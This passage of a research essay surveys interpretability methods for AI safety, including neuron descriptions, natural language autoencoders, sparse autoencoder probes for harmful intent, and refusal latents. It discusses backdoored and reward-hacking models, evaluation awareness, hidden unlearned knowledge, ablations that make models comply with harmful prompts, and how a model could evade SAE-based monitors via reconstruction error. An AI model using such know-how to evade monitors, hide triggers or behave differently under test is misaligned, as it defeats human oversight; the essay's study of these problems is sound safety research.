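Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write a description of each neuron they studied, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given only a neuron's description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a description that mentioned only Colorado would pass even if the neuron also fired on Utah.

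A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values a model guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Models also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions can apply beyond the examples used to write them.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which prompts the researchers examined. Safety work is most concerned with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description drawn from ordinary text may not cover those. The post asks for tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), system prompts, gibberish, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether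 a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Their own work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when this neuron fires did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

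Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, were more pessimistic a few months earlier. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. It adds that the weights between components can be misleading even if the components are interpretable. All components share a residual stream with relatively few dimensions, so two that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracing which neurons drive one another on real inputs, but their results then depend even more on the choice of inputs.

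### Neurons as detectors and audit tools

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage may come partly from combining weak signals from many neurons. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

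Neurons are especially convenient for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning does not rearrange them. An analyst can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the base model, without needing shared latents. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. Like a difference SAE, this approach would not suit two models trained separately.

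They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who judged these models only by their test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Neurons give an analyst a very long list of small parts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns a whole activation into a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of an ordinary token and writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild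 the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as a token. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of ordinary text and asked it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the NLA explained about 30 to 40% of the variance.

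In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser wrote explanations for each activation and got a higher reward for those that led to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's starting behaviour helped keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

An NLA therefore has an unlabelled reconstruction error too. Its reconstructions miss between 20 and 40% of the variance, which is no better than many SAEs. The method also rescales every activation to length one before verbalising it, which discards any information in the length.

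### What the text can lose or invent

The explanation might also contain information that a human reader cannot see, because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together and could develop a private code, for example in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the plain meaning. Cutting explanations to two or three sentences made reconstruction much worse, but that also removes real content.

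Invented details are a bigger problem in practice. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The training goal permits this to some extent, since a wrong title from the right dynasty may still produce nearly the right activation. False claims about the text were common, and further training did not make them less common. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

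Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked against the text, as claims about the text itself can. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain, and no one can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming NLA findings with other methods. They did so for a couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" in advance. They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

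Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other tools can detect it. They don't know how often this would limit an NLA.

### Evaluation awareness and the auditing game

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to being evaluated. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations.

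These rates can be used to compare one test with another, but they don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, evaluation awareness appeared in the NLA explanations less often than the model stated it openly. Sampling only fifty tokens from a long response may partly explain this, but evaluation awareness was also missing from the explanations for tokens next to the open statements. An explanation can evidently leave out something the model is about to write or has just written.

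The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score responses during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models prefer this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

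The SAE in this test had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the habits. Neither the SAE's training text nor the NLA's included the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it already had what that model had learned from them. An auditor at the company that built a model would have the same advantage.

The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. Even the successful set-up missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, so failing to find a hidden motive is only weak evidence that none exists.

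Writing hundreds of tokens for every activation makes it impractical for an auditor to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The unread positions are also a remainder, although the auditor can at least choose which ones to leave out.

### Two teams change priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, proposes working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by results on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and found it hard to tell how reducing an SAE's reconstruction error, without eliminating it, affected what the SAE could do. The team did not argue that others should give up on reverse-engineering whole networks.

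A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months, and on new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that affected real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

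Both teams gave up on full decomposition for reasons of urgency and how to measure progress, not because they had found something dangerous in the remainder. An investigation of one incident can often succeed with an incomplete tool. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

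## Whether catch-all components hide safety-relevant computation

People who worry about what sits in the remainder may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

- *Neglect*: analysts miss a computation because they skip the component that holds it.
- *Accumulation*: ordinary training puts the computation in the catch-all, although nobody intended this.
- *Evasion*: training pressure to avoid detection moves the computation there.

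Whether analysts neglect a catch-all component doesn't depend on how the computation got into it. To establish neglect, someone has to show that analysts reached a wrong conclusion when they left the component out and a better one when they included it.

Showing that safety-relevant content accumulates in a catch-all component requires measurements on a model that nobody has tampered with. A probe should recover the content from the component, and patching the component should change the relevant behaviour. The model's named parts should contain only some of the content, or none. If the component is an SAE's reconstruction error, the result should hold for a second SAE, because each SAE leaves a different error.

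To test for evasion, researchers would have to compare two training runs, one of which penalises the model whenever a monitor detects some behaviour. If the behaviour survives in both runs but moves into the catch-all only in the monitored one, the monitor is the likely cause. Evasion is plausible because a monitor that reads only an SAE's latents has access only to the reconstruction $\hat x$, while the model's later layers read $\hat x+e$. Moving a signal from $\hat x$ to $e$ would lower the penalty while leaving the signal available to the later layers. Training could instead remove the behaviour, as the designers would hope.

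Nobody seems to have made this comparison for a catch-all component. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports that the reconstruction error can carry a behaviour that an intervention on SAE latents had suppressed. Researchers have also shown that a planted trigger can rely on attention-sink positions. In both cases people put the behaviour there deliberately, so the results show that these components can carry such behaviour, but not that it would arise there without deliberate effort.

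### Detecting harmful intent

The best measurement of what an SAE leaves out in a safety task comes from Google DeepMind's project on harmful intent. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported how well probes could detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

They made the task fairly hard by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and, to others, instructions that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were not in the training data. The table gives approximate AUROC, with the reconstruction figures calculated from the losses they reported.

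| What the probe read | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| The reconstruction after extra SAE training on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |

For the new prompts, a probe on the whole activation would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, compared with about 1 in 20 with the reconstruction.

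A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had expected these probes to generalize better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Extra training on chats closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and ordinary ones.

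The reconstruction differs from the activation only by the error, so the error must have contained something useful for the new prompts. An analyst who had tested only familiar prompts would have seen a loss of 0.002 and concluded that the SAE kept everything relevant. Subhash and Josh similarly warn in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its performance on the tasks people care about.

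The reconstruction may still have contained some of the information, with the rest in the error. Suppose that harmful and harmless training prompts differ by 10 units in intent and by 2 units in some accidental pattern of wording. A probe on the whole activation will rely mainly on intent. If the SAE keeps only 1 of the 10 units of intent but reproduces the wording perfectly, a probe on the reconstruction will rely more on wording and will fail when the wording changes, even though the reconstruction still contains a weak intent signal. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether the weak signal was enough to classify them, but Smith and colleagues do not report such a test.

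One reader objected that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. Human labels define "harmful intent", but the model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE would be right to find the model's concept instead. This could explain why no single latent worked. The objection is less convincing for the reconstruction, because a probe on the reconstruction can combine everything the SAE kept.

The SAE also helped the ordinary probe succeed. In an early version of the experiment, one SAE latent separated the two classes suspiciously well. It turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference and other accidental ones before training the final probes, which might otherwise have learned them.

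If an SAE has no latent for something, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found latents for the polite phrases a model uses when it refuses, but none that marked confabulation, where a model invents an answer. The SAE explained only half of the variance, and the paper rightly leaves open whether such a signal exists.

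### Latents that control refusal

Refusal is something the model does, so researchers can test which parts of the model's computation it depends on, whereas detecting intent only requires information to be present somewhere. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) chose 20 latents for each harmful prompt and reversed their effect in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which often made the models comply. As an upper bound, they used steering, which removes a single "refusal direction" from the whole activation.

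*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how often such interventions work. After selected latents were ablated, Llama complied with 70% of 861 harmful prompts, but Gemma with only 33%. Ablating the same number of random active latents had almost no effect, so the selected latents contribute to refusal.

Both studies added the reconstruction error back unchanged, so any refusal signal in the error could still affect the model, and the error probably contains some. Yeo and colleagues passed the refusal direction through SAEs trained on the base model, and the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Whatever its length, a reconstruction at that angle misses at least a quarter of the direction's squared length, since $1-0.86^2\approx0.26$. With SAEs trained further on chats, the similarity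 was 0.98 and the minimum loss was about 4%.

The remaining refusals could also have come from latents that the search missed. The advantage of steering does not prove that the error matters either, because steering acted on every layer and the latent interventions acted on only some. Removing the refusal direction from the error alone would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study did this.

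Yeo and colleagues report another result that seems to contradict Google DeepMind's, but the two projects were scoring different things. Yeo and colleagues tested probes on disguised harmful prompts that had all got past the model's refusal, and counted a probe as right if it called them harmless. A probe on the refusal latents was right 85% of the time in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while a probe on the whole activation was right 52% of the time in Gemma and 3% in Llama. The Llama probe on the whole activation therefore called 97% of the prompts harmful, which is what a detector of harmful intent should do. This is not strong support for DeepMind's result either, because a probe that called every prompt harmful would have scored about the same.

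### Silent latents and the first token

Prakash and colleagues noticed that many of the latents they had identified as critical, 77 of 110 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts in question. When they ablated only the active ones, the number of prompts on which Llama complied fell from about 600 to 372. They attribute this to ablation switching on other latents, which then help restore the refusal. A list of the latents that fire on a prompt would not include these backups.

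In Llama, most of the backups that switched on did so at the start marker, the first token of every prompt. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their analysis because its activations were abnormally large and seemed uninformative. This looks like a clear case of neglect, because researchers skipped an attention sink and later found part of the refusal mechanism there.

 

That conclusion would be hasty, though, because Llama processes text from left to right. Its activations at the first token can't depend on the rest of the prompt, so they can't contain the model's decision about a particular request. The same ablation would have switched on the same latents there whatever the user had asked. The first token can still affect refusal in general. When Prakash and colleagues forced these latents on at the first token, Gemma called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it.

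The automatic descriptions are better evidence that relevant latents get overlooked. In both models, most of the latents the search selected had descriptions about programming or punctuation, so an analyst who searched the descriptions for refusal would have missed them. Three annotators also used the descriptions and example texts to assign a sample of Llama's latents to categories of harm. Only 13% of their majority verdicts matched the categories on which the latents actually fired. Some of the punctuation latents may have had no role in refusal, though, because the search accepted or rejected latents in blocks of five.

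### Clinical hazards

A model can also represent a danger and fail to act on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

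They then trained an SAE and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards. They set the 20 most strongly associated latents to their average values in cases the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the values made no difference.

The experiment is too weak to show that the model's knowledge of hazards was in the reconstruction error rather than in the latents. Changing random latents had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too small. About 1,455 latents were active on each token, and the researchers changed 20. They had trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and they do not say whether they restored the error after editing the latents. They attribute the lack of effect to later layers compensating for the change.

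Adding a direction to the whole activation worked somewhat better. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 correct detections, but it did no better than a random direction at the standard strength.

The gap between how well the probe detected hazards and how often the model's responses flagged them was probably also smaller than it looks. The researchers counted flagged hazards by searching the responses for phrases such as "call your doctor", and a more careful search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising hazards. Physicians had written half of the cases, and 66% of those contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real patient messages, so a probe that recognised only where a case came from would already have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored 0.96 even on the earliest layer, so it may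 have relied heavily on vocabulary.

### The case for concealment

One argument that catch-all components hide safety-relevant computation is that dismissive labels discourage inspection. The excluded first token and the punctuation latents give this argument some support. Standard measurements can also discourage inspection. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers usually score an SAE's interpretability by averaging over its latents with equal weight. An SAE could have 100,000 latents that each respond to one specific pair of words, and 3,000 unreadable latents that do all the reconstruction. About 97% of its latents would be easy to interpret, but most of the latents active on an ordinary sentence would be unreadable. Weighting each latent by how often it fires would reveal this.

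Still, labels have not deterred researchers from studying these components for long. Many have studied attention sinks and dense latents because they looked odd, and have mostly found mundane things, such as text position, confidence and ways for an attention head to do nothing. The argument is stronger for the reconstruction error, which has no individual parts for an analyst to read and label.

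A second argument is that test samples miss rare inputs, which is also why some rare latents look dead. Behaviour that appears only in unusual situations may never occur in the text used to train an SAE. Training then does not push the SAE to learn a latent for that behaviour, and much of the signal is likely to end up in the error even if the model is under no pressure to evade detection.

This seems to be the best argument for concern, but it also applies to the named parts. A latent that an analyst has labelled "punctuation" based on ordinary text could also respond to a trigger that never appears in that text. Testing on a wider range of inputs would help with both the catch-all and the named parts, but searching the catch-all more carefully would not solve the problem.

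### The case against concealment

Some methods can still detect content in a catch-all component. A probe on the whole activation takes $\hat x+e$ as input, so it doesn't matter how an SAE divides the signal between the two. Google DeepMind's results support this argument directly, as the ordinary probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly and the SAE's reconstruction did worse. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

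Probes are limited because someone has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. In a comment on the DeepMind project, Samuel Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. Marks put more weight on cases where people can name the problem but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes, or with what it thinks the user believes. If the two agree in all the available examples, a probe trained on them could learn either one.

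Probes can also fail when someone optimises against them. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful behaviour persisted, but neither probes nor monitors that read SAE latents detected it from the activations. A probe can therefore detect a signal outside the dictionary under ordinary conditions, but may miss it after such optimisation.

Another argument against concealment is that a component active on every input is poorly suited to producing a behaviour specific to some inputs. If the component adds the same vector every time, later layers can't use that vector to detect whether a trigger is present, although the model may still need it, as it seems to need some attention sinks.

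The argument fails if the component's value varies. Suppose a dense latent normally has a strength of 5, give or take 0.1, and rises to 6 when a trigger appears. A record of when the latent fires would show nothing unusual, but a probe on its strength would detect the trigger easily. If the normal variation were 3 instead of 0.1, the trigger would be hard to detect, both for the probe and for any later layer that relied on this latent alone. The model could still combine many weak signals, but so could a probe trained on suitable examples. An always-active latent therefore hides a signal only from analysts who count firings without measuring values.

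### Component by component

In the table, "shown" means measurements have found safety-relevant content or effects in the component. "Plausible" means the component holds or could hold comparable content, and no evidence rules it out. The verdicts concern neglect and accumulation. Evasion is unsupported for every component.

| Component | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background topics and outlier clusters | Plausible | Rare but important documents can end up there |
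| Background classes | Shown | Detectors learn to ignore objects that annotators left unlabelled |
| Attention sink on a fixed start marker | Unsupported | Its content is the same for every prompt |
| Later attention sinks | Plausible | Their content can depend on the prompt |
| Registers | Unsupported | They summarise images, but models seem to need little of what they store |
| Sink logits | Unsupported | They are constants and store nothing about the input |
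| Latents counted as dead | Plausible | Some may fire on rare inputs |
| Dense latents | Plausible | Some regulate confidence, and more than half have no explanation |
| Reconstruction error | Shown for information, plausible for computation | It holds part of the signal for harmful intent |
| Shared latents in crosscoders | Plausible | Some differences between models count as shared |
| Shared experts | Unsupported | Studies have found only general effects on prediction |
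| Parameters reserved for hazardous knowledge | Shown, by design | Developers direct the knowledge there |
| Weak neuron activations | Plausible | Discarding them can damage reasoning |

The answer is clearest for background classes, where the danger is an ordinary labeling problem. Objects that annotators left out accumulate in the background class, and designers can find this problem by testing the detector on those objects.

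The loss of performance on new prompts shows that part of the signal for harmful intent is in the reconstruction error, but not that the model uses that part. Patching experiments have shown that error nodes can influence a model's choice of verb, and the natural next step is a similar experiment on refusal or deception. Until someone does one, it is reasonable to expect the error to matter for safety-relevant behaviour too, because nothing about grammar makes an SAE especially likely to miss it.

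The evidence comes close to showing that dense latents hide safety-relevant computation. A latent that makes the model more or less confident could affect whether it answers a dangerous question or expresses uncertainty. Nobody seems to have tested such a latent on a safety task, and its function is so general that it may be irrelevant to most safety tasks.

The verdict on shared experts reflects a lack of investigation more than reassuring results. Their output varies from token to token, so the argument about constants does not apply to them. An expert that contributes to every token probably contributes to refusals and deceptive answers, but so does most of the model. A stronger verdict would require evidence that a particular harmful behaviour depends on the shared expert much more than ordinary text does.

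Reserved parameters reverse the usual concern, because the risk is that what they are meant to contain may leak into the rest of the model. An auditor should therefore spend more effort on the parts that remain after the reserved parameters are deleted than on the reserved parameters themselves.
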